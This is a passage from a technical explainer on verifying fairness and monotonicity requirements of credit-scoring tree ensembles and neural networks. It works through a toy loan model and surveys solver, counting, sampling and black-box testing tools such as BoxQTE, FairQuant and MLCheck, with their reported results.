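| Boosted trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 9 minutes |
| Random forest, depth 20 | 94.5% | 42 minutes |
| Random forest, depth 20, trained with added noise | 93.7% | 15 hours |

A random forest averages trees trained separately, while boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of those before it. Here the shallow boosted trees were about two percentage points less accurate than the best ensemble, and the check took seconds. A lender that expects to prove requirements would benefit from considering this tradeoff before training.

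### Conditions under which sex cannot matter

When B is false, the lender may still want to know for whom it holds. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues compute this in two steps. An existing analysis first returns a set of boxes that together contain every input for which a change in the sensitive feature could change the decision. A second program then looks for short conditions that no input in those boxes meets.

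The loan model has one such box, where income is below 60 and there are no defaults. Two conditions exclude it, "income is at least 60" and "one or more defaults", and adding either to B gives a narrower version that holds. For example, "if two applicants have the same income of at least 60, the same number of defaults and different groups, they get the same decision". A loan officer can understand these conditions without knowing about solvers.

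Calzavara and colleagues tried this on random forests of 5 to 13 trees, with sex as the sensitive feature. They measured how many people in the test set, and how many randomly generated inputs, met none of the conditions:

| Data set | People in the test set without a proof | Random inputs without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.3–1.4% | 11–35% |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 23–42% | 35–57% |
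| Health (mortality) | 0.8–2% | 3–26% |

An input can lack a proof without being a counterexample, because the boxes can be larger than necessary. The difference between the columns matters more, because an auditor who looked only at the Adult test set would conclude that sex hardly ever affects the forests' predictions, while the forests may use it in up to a third of the input space. Whether that is a problem depends on how many future applicants resemble the random inputs.

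For the largest forests, the search for conditions took between 13 seconds and 30 minutes, not counting the first step. Ten conditions covered about 90% of the test set for Adult and for Health. But running time grew exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and 13 trees is few compared with the 100 that the widely used library scikit-learn builds by default.

### Monotonicity by construction

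A developer can also train a model so that a requirement holds automatically. Boosted-tree libraries such as XGBoost can do this for monotonicity requirements, such as a rule that the score must never fall as income rises. During training, the library rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income side the lower value.

This rule alone is not enough, because later splits on other features could push a value on the low side above one on the high side. The program therefore takes the midpoint of the split's two values and keeps all later values on the low side at or below it and all those on the high side at or above it. For example, if a split at an income of 60 gives −1 and +2, the midpoint is 0.5, so no leaf on the low side can exceed 0.5 and no leaf on the high side can be less than 0.5.

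Each tree is then monotonic in income, and so is their sum. If x′ has a higher income than x but is otherwise identical, every tree gives x′ at least as many points as x, so their sum does too. ∎ This two-line proof covers any number of trees, whereas checking an arbitrary ensemble for monotonicity requires searching over pairs of inputs.

The training constraint is stricter than the requirement. If one tree adds 2 points at an income of 60 and another deducts 0.5 at the same income, the ensemble is monotonic, but training under the constraint would never produce the second tree. For a model trained without the constraint, only a check of the whole ensemble can establish monotonicity. Such a check also guards against faults in the training software. Devos and colleagues checked XGBoost models trained with the constraint on a small artificial data set and confirmed that they were monotonic.

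### Bounds and cases in a neural network

Solvers for ReLU networks also try to avoid going through every combination of cases. A network with two inputs and three ReLU units shows how:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that y is at most 1. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs:

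1. x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs something between 0 and 1.
2. x2 lies between 0 and 1, so the second unit passes it on unchanged.
3. −x2 is never positive, so the third unit always outputs 0.

Adding these ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which does not show whether the requirement holds. The value 2 is not a counterexample, because reaching it would require x2 to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both units use the same x2.

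A tighter method bounds each unit's output with a formula in the inputs x1 and x2. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), a straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. For the first unit, l is −1 and u is 1, so its output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 from the second unit gives y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 but still doesn't prove the requirement.

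The solver now splits on the first unit, the only one whose case is still open:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the first unit outputs x1 − x2. Then y = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1, which is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0. Then y = x2, which is at most 1.

The requirement holds in both cases, which completes the proof. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. Its three units have eight combinations of cases, but the bounds had already settled two of the units, so only two combinations remained. Most solvers for ReLU networks alternate between computing bounds and splitting an unsettled unit into cases, each of which gives tighter bounds.

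### Pair requirements on networks

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) checks pair requirements by merging two copies of a network into one product network, whose output shows whether the decisions for two people differ. The product network has twice as many inputs and units as the original, and the condition rarely fixes any of them.

For *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 units, most of them from Kaggle, a site where developers share models. They tested whether changing only age, sex or race could change a decision. With a limit of 30 hours, the general-purpose solver Z3 reached a verdict on only one of the 25. Their own tool divides the input space into boxes, computes bounds within each box and removes units that always output 0 there, as the third unit does in the example above. In 30 minutes per network, it found counterexamples for 19 and reached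 no verdict on six. With an hour and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three of those six. It did not prove the requirement for any network as a whole.

The results for individual boxes are more informative because they show a developer where to look. In one German Credit network, the tool found counterexamples in two of the 201 boxes and proved the requirement in the other 199. There were 16,000 boxes for the networks trained on Adult, and the tool settled fewer than 5% of them in half an hour for any network.

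When removing inactive units was not enough, the tool also removed units that were never active on 1,000 simulated inputs and whose values stayed small. A proof then applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using in place of the original. Some counterexamples describe unusual people, such as a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race.

Ordinary networks unsurprisingly fail, because nothing in their training discourages them from using sex or race somewhere in the input space, and a single pair of inputs is enough to refute the requirement. A developer who wants a proof probably has to train the network for it.

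### Training a network to meet a requirement

Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty is an upper bound, computed on the product network, on how far the outputs for two people can differ. After training, they check the result with a solver, because a small penalty guarantees nothing. They divide the input space by its categories, so that each part has one fixed combination of values such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of parts without a counterexample. The table gives their results for pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute:

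| Data set | Accuracy without and with the penalty | Parts proved without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6%, 82.3% | 1.8%, 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3%, 72.7% | 14.8%, 92.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.3%, 65.1% | 47.2%, 100% |
| Law School (bar exam) | 87.6%, 84.9% | 34.2%, 70.1% |

These gains are large compared with the loss of two or three percentage points of accuracy. However, the percentages are shares of the parts of the input space, not of people, and one part may contain thousands of applicants while another contains none.

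The penalty also applies more broadly than the requirement. The derivation of the bound drops the condition that the two people be similar, so the penalty limits the difference between the outputs for any two people. It reaches zero only if the network gives everybody the same output. Khedr and Shoukry recognise that a network can look fair by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so they report the share of positive decisions, which usually changed little.

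In one of their tests of a stricter requirement, which also allows small differences in numerical features, the share of positive decisions on the Law School data fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. On Adult and COMPAS, the solver proved this requirement in every part. The chain argument against tolerances applies within each part, because the categories there are fixed. If the tolerance covers every numerical feature, everyone in a proved part therefore gets the same decision. The Adult network's decisions would then depend only on the categories, not on age or hours worked, yet it still reached an accuracy of 82.3%.

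### Checks around known people

Some tools check only inputs close to the records of people in a data set, which is much faster. *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested each of nine networks, with 11 to 202 units, on 100 people. The first test changed only the protected attribute, and 74% to 89% of the people passed. All 100 checks together took less than a second, but this test doesn't require a solver, since one can run the model on both versions of a record. When the test also allowed small changes in the numerical features, the checks took up to several minutes and fewer people passed.

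They then retrained three of the networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicts a person's sex from the first network's predictions, and the first is trained to make this harder. Group measures such as the ratio of approval rates improved for all three, but the share of people who passed the check with small changes generally fell. Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing works on the kinds of people in the training data and fails where there is little data. Whatever the cause, a lender can't use better group measures as evidence that a network meets a pair requirement.

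Checking a requirement near the people in the training data also doesn't prove that it holds for everyone else. Khedr and Shoukry trained one network on the Adult dataset, and the solver found no violations near the training data. But when the solver checked the whole input space in parts, it could prove the requirement in only 66% of them.

### Confidence thresholds and larger networks

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues checked their version with a confidence threshold on networks of up to 50 units. For a German Credit network, the solver Marabou proved in about ten seconds that neither gender nor age changes a decision made with confidence above 0.5. This covers nearly everyone, because confidence is never below 0.5 when there are two classes. Marabou can't handle the softmax step exactly, so they replaced its curve with 35 straight pieces that are off by at most 0.005. Their soundness theorem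 raises the threshold by twice that error, so the proof covers true confidences above 0.51.

A COMPAS network did worse. In 26 seconds, Marabou found two people who differ in ethnicity and get different predictions, although the network's confidence in one of the predictions was above 99%. Proving that no such pairs exist at a threshold of 99.9% took nearly three hours.

They also proved that their Adult network is robust above a confidence of 0.5, meaning that small changes to any feature leave the decision the same. At such a low threshold, the chain argument applies almost in full, so continuous features can hardly affect this network's decisions unless the tolerance is tiny. Its accuracy was 77%. In the version of Adult that Calzavara and colleagues used, 75% of people earn below the cutoff, so always answering "below" would be almost as accurate. A network may be easy to prove things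 about because it has learned very little.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method. A zonotope describes a range of values as a centre plus several terms that can each vary between −1 and 1. Different units share these terms, so the method tracks some of the cancellations that interval arithmetic loses. The new part is a third zonotope that tracks the difference between the two copies of the network from layer to layer.

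The four-unit network that computes the loan model's sums shows why this helps. Its sum is −3 + 3·u1 − 3·u2 + 2.5·u3 + 1.5·u4, and only u4 depends on group. If one looks at each copy separately, each sum can be anywhere from −3 to 4, so the two could differ by as much as 7. If one follows the difference instead, the first three units cancel because the two applicants have the same income and defaults. The sums then differ by 1.5 times the difference in u4, so by at most 1.5.

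Athavale and colleagues report results with this method for a network with 500 ReLU units and for one with six layers of 50 units. They say earlier work was limited to 15 units. That limit concerns proofs with a confidence threshold, since the Fairify experiments had already found counterexamples in a network of 318 units. The new method also checks a weaker requirement, under which two people must get the same decision only if the network is confident about both. If a network approves one applicant with 95% confidence and declines an otherwise identical applicant from another group with 60% confidence, the 2024 definition with a threshold of 0.9 counts the pair as a violation, but the new one does not. Athavale and colleagues justify the weaker requirement by pointing to systems in which a person reviews uncertain cases.

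The tested networks include one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises movements from wearable sensors. Success on these networks does not guarantee success on a credit model, but credit models often have far fewer inputs than the largest network here, which has 561. A few hundred units is a realistic size for a network that uses tabular data. Language models have billions of weights, and none of these methods comes close to proving a pair requirement for one. The results are more promising for tree ensembles, because VERITAS gave usable limits for up to 500 trees.

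### What a timeout means

If a solver times out, the requirement may be true or false, so a report that counts timeouts as passes would overstate the evidence. The number of timeouts depends on the solver, the computer and the time limit as well as the model.

Timeouts are also unevenly distributed. In the Adult experiment with 30 trees, they occurred only for p between 0.8 and 0.85, where the answer changes from "there is a pair" to "there is none". In the COMPAS network, finding a counterexample took seconds at a threshold of 99%, and the proof at 99.9% took hours. A solver can find a counterexample early when a requirement is badly broken, and rough bounds are enough for a proof when it holds by a wide margin. The cases in between are often the slow ones. A lender whose query times out could therefore try a slightly weaker requirement, such as one with a higher confidence threshold, which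 the solver may be able to prove.

Partial results remain valid after a solver times out. If the solver has proved a requirement for all incomes above 40, that proof holds even if the requirement fails for lower incomes. The lender could use the model only for applicants with incomes above 40 and decide the others by a different method until the remaining incomes have been checked.

### Wrong verdicts and proof certificates

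Solvers are complicated programs and contain errors, such as the one that made the Python version of Marabou return false counterexamples. A wrong "holds" verdict is harder to notice than a false counterexample, because it comes with no input on which to run the model.

One cause is rounding. If three trees give an applicant 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 points, the exact sum is 0, so a model that approves only sums above 0 should decline. But in the 64-bit arithmetic that most computers use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and the model approves. A solver that calculates with exact numbers would prove that the model declines this applicant, even though the bank's program would approve them. To avoid this, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool uses the same 32-bit numbers as the software that trained the trees and adds them in the same way. They note that the tool would need to change for any library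 that uses 64-bit numbers or divides before adding.

Running a second, independent solver catches some errors. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network solvers, gives many tools the same queries. If one tool reports that a requirement holds and another produces a counterexample that works on the model, the first tool is wrong. A lender can also plant an error, for instance by changing one leaf so that the requirement fails, and check that the solver finds it. But two solvers may share a mistake, and a planted error tests only one kind of fault.

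A proof certificate, which is a record of the solver's reasoning that a much simpler program can check, gives stronger evidence. For the three-unit network, the certificate would list the two cases and a contradiction for each. In the case x1 ≥ x2, a counterexample would need 1 < y. The input range gives x1 ≤ 1, and adding the two inequalities gives x1 < y, which contradicts y = x1 in this case. The other case works the same way with x2.

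Proofs for larger networks follow the same pattern. If the linear inequalities for a case have no solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as 0 < 0. The certificate contains those multipliers. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then does the multiplication and addition for each case. Because it doesn't have to search, the checker can be short enough for an auditor to read in full, so the auditor no longer has to trust the solver.

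A certificate can be long because it needs an entry for every case the solver considered, and for a hard requirement there may be millions. The checker should also do its arithmetic exactly, to avoid rounding errors.

Another safeguard is a mathematical proof that the method is sound. Athavale and colleagues formalised the core of their soundness proof for differential zonotopes in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments. This rules out an error in the theory, but the code that carries out the method could still contain a mistake. A certificate would expose that mistake in any run where it led to a false proof. Neither safeguard can detect a query that fails to express what the bank meant. A certificate for the query with "sum < 0" in place of "sum ≤ 0" would pass every check.

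## Measuring how often a requirement fails

A counterexample proves that a requirement is false, but it doesn't show how often the requirement fails. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) checked 32 neural networks against a requirement like B and found counterexamples in all of them. It could prove that the protected attribute makes no difference on 99.8% of the input space for one network, but on only 19% for another. Counting counterexamples is not much more informative. Biswas and Rajan's Fairify tool found 194 in one German Credit network, which accepts more than 435 trillion different inputs.

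A more useful number is the failing share, the proportion of inputs on which the requirement fails. Requirement B fails on an input if changing only the applicant's group changes the decision. In the loan model, B fails for applicants with no defaults and an income below 60. Those incomes make up 60/200 of the income range, and zero is one of six possible numbers of defaults, so B fails on 60/200 × 1/6 = 5% of the input space. This calculation is hard for larger models because it must count every failing input exactly once.

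### Pairing the boxes of a tree ensemble

In December 2025, Zhao and colleagues presented BoxQTE, a program that computes the failing share of a tree ensemble. The boxes covered by the possible combinations of leaves don't overlap, and together they fill the whole input space. BoxQTE works through them as follows:

1. Take a box and note its size and decision.
2. Use a solver to find every box with the opposite decision that someone in the first box could reach through a change in the protected attribute. If the requirement has a tolerance, the other features may also change by that amount.
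3. For each of these boxes, work out which part of the first box can reach it.
4. Measure the combined size of these parts, counting any overlap once.
5. Repeat for the remaining boxes and add up the results.

The program can stop at any time and still give a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit assumes that nothing in the unchecked boxes fails, and the upper limit assumes that everything in them does. In the loan model, the limits develop like this:

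| Box | Size | Failing part | Failing share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| income at least 60, defaults | 58.3% | none | 0–41.7% |
| income below 60, defaults | 25% | none | 0–16.7% |
| income at least 60, no defaults, group 1 | 5.8% | none | 0–10.8% |
| income at least 60, no defaults, group 0 | 5.8% | none | 0–5% |
| income below 60, no defaults, group 1 | 2.5% | all | 2.5–5% |
| income below 60, no defaults, group 0 | 2.5% | all | 5% |

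Starting with the largest boxes narrows the range fastest. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the limits were 1.4 percentage points apart after 250 seconds with this ordering and 60.5 points apart without it.

They tested BoxQTE on boosted ensembles of 50 trees with a depth of 3. It found the exact share for all 25 combinations of data set and requirement, in 131 seconds on average. A method that repeatedly splits the input space, adapted from tools for neural networks, finished at most nine of the 25 within ten minutes. These are some of the results for people who differ only in the protected attribute:

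| Data set | Protected attribute | Failing share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | age | 8.17% | 102 seconds |
| German Credit | gender | 2.19% | 31 seconds |
| COMPAS | gender | 1.46% | 34 seconds |
| Adult | age | 0.36% | 26 seconds |
| German Credit | age | 0.04% | 27 seconds |
| Adult | gender or race | 0% | under 0.1 seconds |

Although the age requirement fails in only 0.04% of the input space for German Credit, BoxQTE drew nearly a million counterexamples from that region in about five seconds. The zeros for Adult probably mean that no tree in the ensemble splits on gender or race. This is specific to the ensemble, since the 30 trees that Devos and colleagues trained on Adult did use sex.

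The number of box pairs rises steeply as an ensemble grows, which Zhao and colleagues call the method's main limitation. For an ensemble of several hundred deeper trees, the method may give only a range for how often the requirement fails.

### Counting regions instead of measuring them

XCount, which Naik and colleagues published in May 2026, counts regions regardless of their size. It divides each feature's range at every threshold the trees use for that feature. The loan model has one threshold per feature, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions. A region is sensitive if changing the protected feature can move the sum by more than a chosen gap. With a gap of 1, four of the eight regions are sensitive to group, because group moves the sum by 1.5 for everyone without defaults. The decision changes in only two of those four, which make up 25% of all regions but 5% of the input space.

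The program splits the task into smaller problems, one for each pair of nearby values of the protected feature. For each pair, it subtracts one sum from the other and finds the regions where the difference exceeds the gap. The same region can appear in several problems. For example, a 35-year-old's score might differ by more than the gap from those of otherwise identical people in both the next younger and the next older age band.

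To avoid counting such a region twice, XCount keeps a random sample of the regions found so far. Before adding regions from a new problem, it removes from the sample any that the new problem also contains. When the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it divides the sample size by the rate, so 5,000 regions kept at a rate of one in eight give an estimate of 40,000.

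Naik and colleagues proved that the estimate is within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. Their experiments used a margin of 10% and a probability of at least 90%. They tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees on ten data sets and allowed half an hour per problem. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 problems, while Ganak, the best of the other counting programs, finished 721. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

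Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that lets a credit model be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With a 10% margin, the estimate would have to be 0.9% or lower. But XCount's result would not settle whether the model complies, because the share of regions that are sensitive can differ from the share of the input space, as the loan model shows. Region counts are better suited to comparing models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on Adult with increasingly strong complexity penalties, and split the features at every threshold used by any of the models, so that all the models had the same regions. The number of sensitive regions tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy barely changed.

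### Certified, falsified and undecided shares

A neural network doesn't divide its input space into boxes, so tools for networks create them by splitting the space. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) joins two copies of a network, as CertiFair does, and uses a solver to search the whole input space for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the program cuts the space in half along some other feature and searches both halves. Each region without a counterexample adds to the share of the input space counted as fair.

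The share of the input space proven fair is only a lower limit on the true share, because a region with even one counterexample doesn't count toward the proven share until further splits isolate the counterexample. On COMPAS networks with 50 to 250 units, one version of DeepGemini proved within half an hour that race makes no difference on 31% to 70% of the input space, depending on the size of the network.

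FairQuant uses bounds on the network's output instead of a solver. For each box, it computes one range of possible outputs for the first group and another for the second:

- If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the whole box is certified.
- If they lie on opposite sides, the requirement fails for every pair in the box, and the box is falsified.
- Otherwise the box is undecided, and the program splits it.

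In an example from Kim and colleagues, a small network makes hiring decisions based on gender, an interview score from 1 to 5, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 30 pairs of a man and a woman with the same score and experience. The bounds for the whole input space are inconclusive. After splitting on the interview score, FairQuant certifies the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, which are 40% of the total. After a second split, it also certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, another 20%.

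The program splits a box at most 20 times, when it is about a millionth of the input space. After 15 splits, it also tests up to ten random people in each box and stops splitting if it finds a counterexample. Whatever remains stays undecided. The results varied widely:

| Network | Units | Time | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 124 | 1 second | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
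| Bank Marketing, age | 80 | 5 seconds | 94.2% | 0% | 5.8% |
| German Credit, age | 9 | 7 seconds | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Adult, gender | 128 | 4 minutes | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

The COMPAS network, with 10,000 units, was easier to check than the Adult network, probably because COMPAS has only six input features and Adult has 13. FairQuant splits the inputs, so extra features add more difficulty than extra units. In the Adult network, FairQuant found 71,012 counterexamples but no box in which every pair fails. The failing share for that network could be anywhere from almost 0 to 80.9%, and a report that gave only the falsified share would make it look better than the COMPAS network.

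### From input space to applicants

BoxQTE, DeepGemini and FairQuant measure shares of the input space, so they treat an income of 190 as being as common as an income of 40. Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants earn below 60 and, independently of income, 70% have no defaults. Requirement B then fails for 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of applicants, although it fails on 5% of the input space. If half of the applicants for whom it fails are in group 0, the model declines 14% of all applicants but would have approved them in the other group.

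The failing share of the input space also depends on the ranges chosen for the features. If the lender's form accepted incomes up to 1,000 instead of 200, the failing share would drop from 5% to 1%, even though the model would make the same decision about every existing applicant.

Kim and colleagues point out that their method also works when some values are more common than others in the population. The program then weights each box by the probability that an applicant falls into it. If the features are independent, that probability is the product of one probability per feature, but usually they aren't. For example, if 40% of applicants earn below 60 and 70% have no defaults, the share with both could be anything from 10% to 40%. The lender therefore needs data on how the features occur together.

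Adding up box probabilities also works for group requirements. The University of Pennsylvania slides use a hiring rule that makes an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. In the assumed population, men average 15 years of experience and women average 10, both with a standard deviation of 5. Adding up the box probabilities gives an offer rate of about 98% for men and 84% for women. The ratio is 0.86, which satisfies a guideline that minority candidates should get offers at a rate at least 80% of the majority's.

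Programs that prove statements about such probabilities are called probabilistic verifiers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes one that splits a network's input space into boxes and bounds the output in each. It then uses the boxes whose bounds settle the outcome to limit each probability from both sides. The program took less than a minute on problems that an earlier tool, FairSquare, couldn't solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues prefer guaranteed limits to statistical estimates in high-risk uses. The guarantee covers the calculation but not the assumed population. If women in the real applicant pool average eight years of experience instead of the assumed ten, the limits proved for the hiring rule may not hold for that pool.

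The share of cases that fail also counts every failure equally. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) therefore counts how many clearly distinct outcomes one person could get as their protected attributes vary. A model that gives the same person five different scores under five racial categories is more arbitrary than one that gives two, even if both fail for the same number of people.

### Sampling from a population

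A lender can also estimate the failing share by drawing applicants at random and testing the requirement on each. For requirement B, the lender runs the model twice per applicant, once with each group. The lender doesn't need to know how the model works inside or whether anyone repaid.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) used sampling to check a group requirement on a sketch-classifying network with about 16 million parameters. The check took 697 seconds, with a probability of error of at most one in ten billion. Their program sets the number of samples as it runs. Ordinary error formulas require a sample size fixed in advance, because someone who checks after every draw and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong too often. The program instead uses formulas that remain valid under repeated checking.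 It may never stop if the true value lies exactly on the limit, such as a ratio of exactly 0.8.

Often the sample contains no failures. If a requirement fails for a share p of applicants, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If a sample of 3,000 applicants contains no failures, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because at any higher rate a sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

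Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to Hanley's 1983 paper and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. The rule gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality, which the Pennsylvania slides use for approval rates. Hoeffding's inequality has to work for any rate, so its margin at the same confidence is about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 samples.

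As O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, the rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. For a lender, this has several consequences:

- The sample has to come from the people the model will decide about. Last year's applicants may be a poor guide after a recession or a new advertising campaign.
- Three thousand records from 1,000 people who each applied three times contain less information than 3,000 separate people.
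- If developers find failures, repair the model and test it on the same sample again, the bound no longer applies. They need a new sample.

Showing that failures are rare also requires large samples. To show that a failure affects fewer than one applicant in a million, a lender would need three million samples with no failures. Running the model three million times takes little compute, but few lenders have that many suitable records. They could generate artificial applicants from a population model, but the result would then depend on the population model. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso propose analysing the network's structure first to reduce the sampling needed. For example, if a solver has already proved the requirement for applicants with incomes above 60, the lender only has to sample applicants with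 incomes of 60 or below.

### The failure rate among people who meet the condition

A requirement can hold for nearly all applicants and still fail often among those it was written for. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants meet the condition P, and that the model violates the consequence Q for 50 of them. The statement "if P then Q" is false for those 50 and true for the other 9,950, so it holds for 99.5% of all applicants but only 50% of those who meet P.

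The first figure is the probability of the implication, and the second is the conditional probability of Q given P. They differ because an implication is true for everyone who doesn't meet its condition. The narrower the condition, the higher the first figure tends to be, whatever the model does. Requirement C, which requires approval for everyone with an income of at least 60, has a broad condition, so the gap is smaller. In the population described above, 60% of applicants meet the condition, and the model wrongly declines the 30% of them who have a default, or 18% of all applicants. The implication therefore holds for 82% of applicants, and the conditional probability is 70%.

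The conditional probability is usually the relevant measure for a requirement that guarantees something to a group of people. It also helps identify vacuous requirements. If nobody meets P, the implication holds for 100% of applicants, but the conditional probability is undefined because its denominator is zero. Zhao and colleagues use a conditional measure when they apply a confidence threshold, since they then calculate the failing share only among inputs above it.

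Estimating a conditional probability takes more data than estimating an unconditional one, because only people who meet the condition count. If 1% of applicants meet P, a sample of 3,000 with no failures includes only about 30 such people. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 10% on their failure rate, not 0.1%. Bastani and colleagues draw people from the population model and discard those who don't meet the condition. If 1% meet it, they would have to draw about 300,000 people to keep 3,000.

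### Who can accept a small failure rate

Mangal and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. Because training involves chance, they consider it highly unlikely that any trained network behaves correctly on every input. Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a fair share above 95% for networks that approve credit. The loan model has a fair share of exactly 95%, so it would miss this standard. If the income range went up to 210 instead of 200, the model would pass even though group would still decide the outcome for 28% of applicants. Such a standard should at least be based on applicants instead of the input space.

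Even a low failure rate among applicants means something different from a low defect rate in manufacturing, where the one defective part in a thousand could be any of them. If a trained classifier wrongly declines an applicant, it will decline them again if they reapply with the same record, and it will decline anyone else with that record.

Whether a small failure rate is acceptable depends largely on whom the failures harm. A lender that wants its model to decline everyone with a default, to limit its own losses, can tolerate exceptions for 0.1% of applicants. If a requirement protects applicants, a legislator or regulator should decide, because the lender would be accepting harm to other people. Some rules include a tolerance, such as the 80% guideline for job offers, but Regulation B's rule against assigning a negative value to an elderly applicant's age doesn't include a percentage.

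A requirement should allow no failures if it entitles each person to a particular outcome. If every household below an income limit is entitled to a benefit, a household that the model wrongly refuses is not helped by correct decisions about 99.9% of the others. Zero failures may also be easy to achieve in such cases, because the agency can apply the income rule in ordinary code before the model runs and leave only the remaining households to the model.

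Pair requirements are harder to enforce this way, but an exact method such as BoxQTE identifies the regions where they fail. The lender can then replace the model's decisions in those regions with a fixed rule, such as approving everyone with no defaults and an income below 60. This changes fewer decisions when the failing share is smaller, so a low rate is often a better reason to repair a model than to tolerate its failures. This doesn't work for the Adult network with 80.9% undecided, because a fixed rule would have to replace the model almost everywhere.

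## Testing a model from its inputs and outputs

Solvers and exact counting methods use a model's trees or weights. A lender that buys a credit model from a vendor may not have these, and may only be able to submit an applicant's record and receive a decision. It can still test an if-then requirement by choosing inputs that meet the condition, running the model and checking the outputs. Software engineers call this black-box testing. Choosing the inputs is hard because a requirement may fail on only a tiny part of the input space.

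### MLCheck

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, describe a tool that uses a solver to choose the inputs, even though the solver has no access to the model's internals. The user writes the condition as "Assume" statements and the consequence as an "Assert" statement, inside ordinary Python code. Requirement B becomes:

```
mut = loan_model      # the model under test
income, defaults, group = 0, 1, 2    # positions of the features

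Assume('x[income] == y[income]', income)
Assume('x[defaults] == y[defaults]', defaults)
Assume('x[group] != y[group]', group)

Assert('mut.predict(x) == mut.predict(y)')
```

Here x and y are two applicants who must have the same income and number of defaults but belong to different groups. The version printed in the paper handles any number of features by looping over "range(0, f_size - 1)", where f_size is the number of features. In Python, this loop skips the last feature. If that feature were the number of defaults, the two applicants could differ in it, and the tool would report discrimination whenever the model treated a person with a default worse than one without.

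MLCheck then searches for counterexamples in five steps:

1. Generate random applicants and record the real model's decision on each.
2. Train a simpler model to imitate these decisions. The user can choose a decision tree or a small neural network, which by default has two hidden layers of ten units.
3. Translate the imitation and the negated requirement into a formula, and ask the solver Z3 for counterexamples. Requirement B needs two copies of the imitation.
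4. Run the real model on each counterexample. If the real model also violates the requirement, keep the counterexample as a failed test. Otherwise, add the input and the real decision to the training data.
5. Retrain the imitation and repeat until the number of samples reaches a limit.

Suppose the random applicants in step 1 include nobody in group 0 with no defaults and an income between 58 and 66. The decision tree would then probably place the income threshold for these people at 62 instead of 60. The solver might return two applicants with incomes of 61 and no defaults, because the tree declines the one in group 0. The real model gives them sums of 2.5 and 4 and approves both, so MLCheck discards the pair and uses it to correct the tree. A pair with incomes of 50 passes the re-run, because the real sums are −0.5 and 1 and the model approves only one of the two.

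An inaccurate imitation therefore can't cause a false report, but it can hide failures. If the loan model also used group for applicants with an income of exactly 137 and three defaults, the random applicants would probably include none of them. The solver could then prove that the imitation satisfies B for those applicants, but the proof wouldn't apply to the real model.

### How many failures MLCheck found

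Sharma and colleagues trained six classifiers on each of two data sets, Adult and German Credit, and tested whether changing a person's sex changed the prediction. Two of the six training methods were designed to prevent discrimination. The researchers compared MLCheck with two earlier tools, SG and Aequitas, and limited MLCheck to 1,000 samples per run. The table gives the average number of failing pairs over 20 runs on German Credit:

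| Classifier | MLCheck, tree imitation | MLCheck, network imitation | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 145 | 79 | 63 | 63 |
| Decision tree | 396 | 18 | 239 | 19 |
| Naive Bayes | 3 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Random forest | 155 | 69 | 251 | 10 |
| First fairness-aware method | 0 | 20 | could not run | could not run |
| Second fairness-aware method | 121 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

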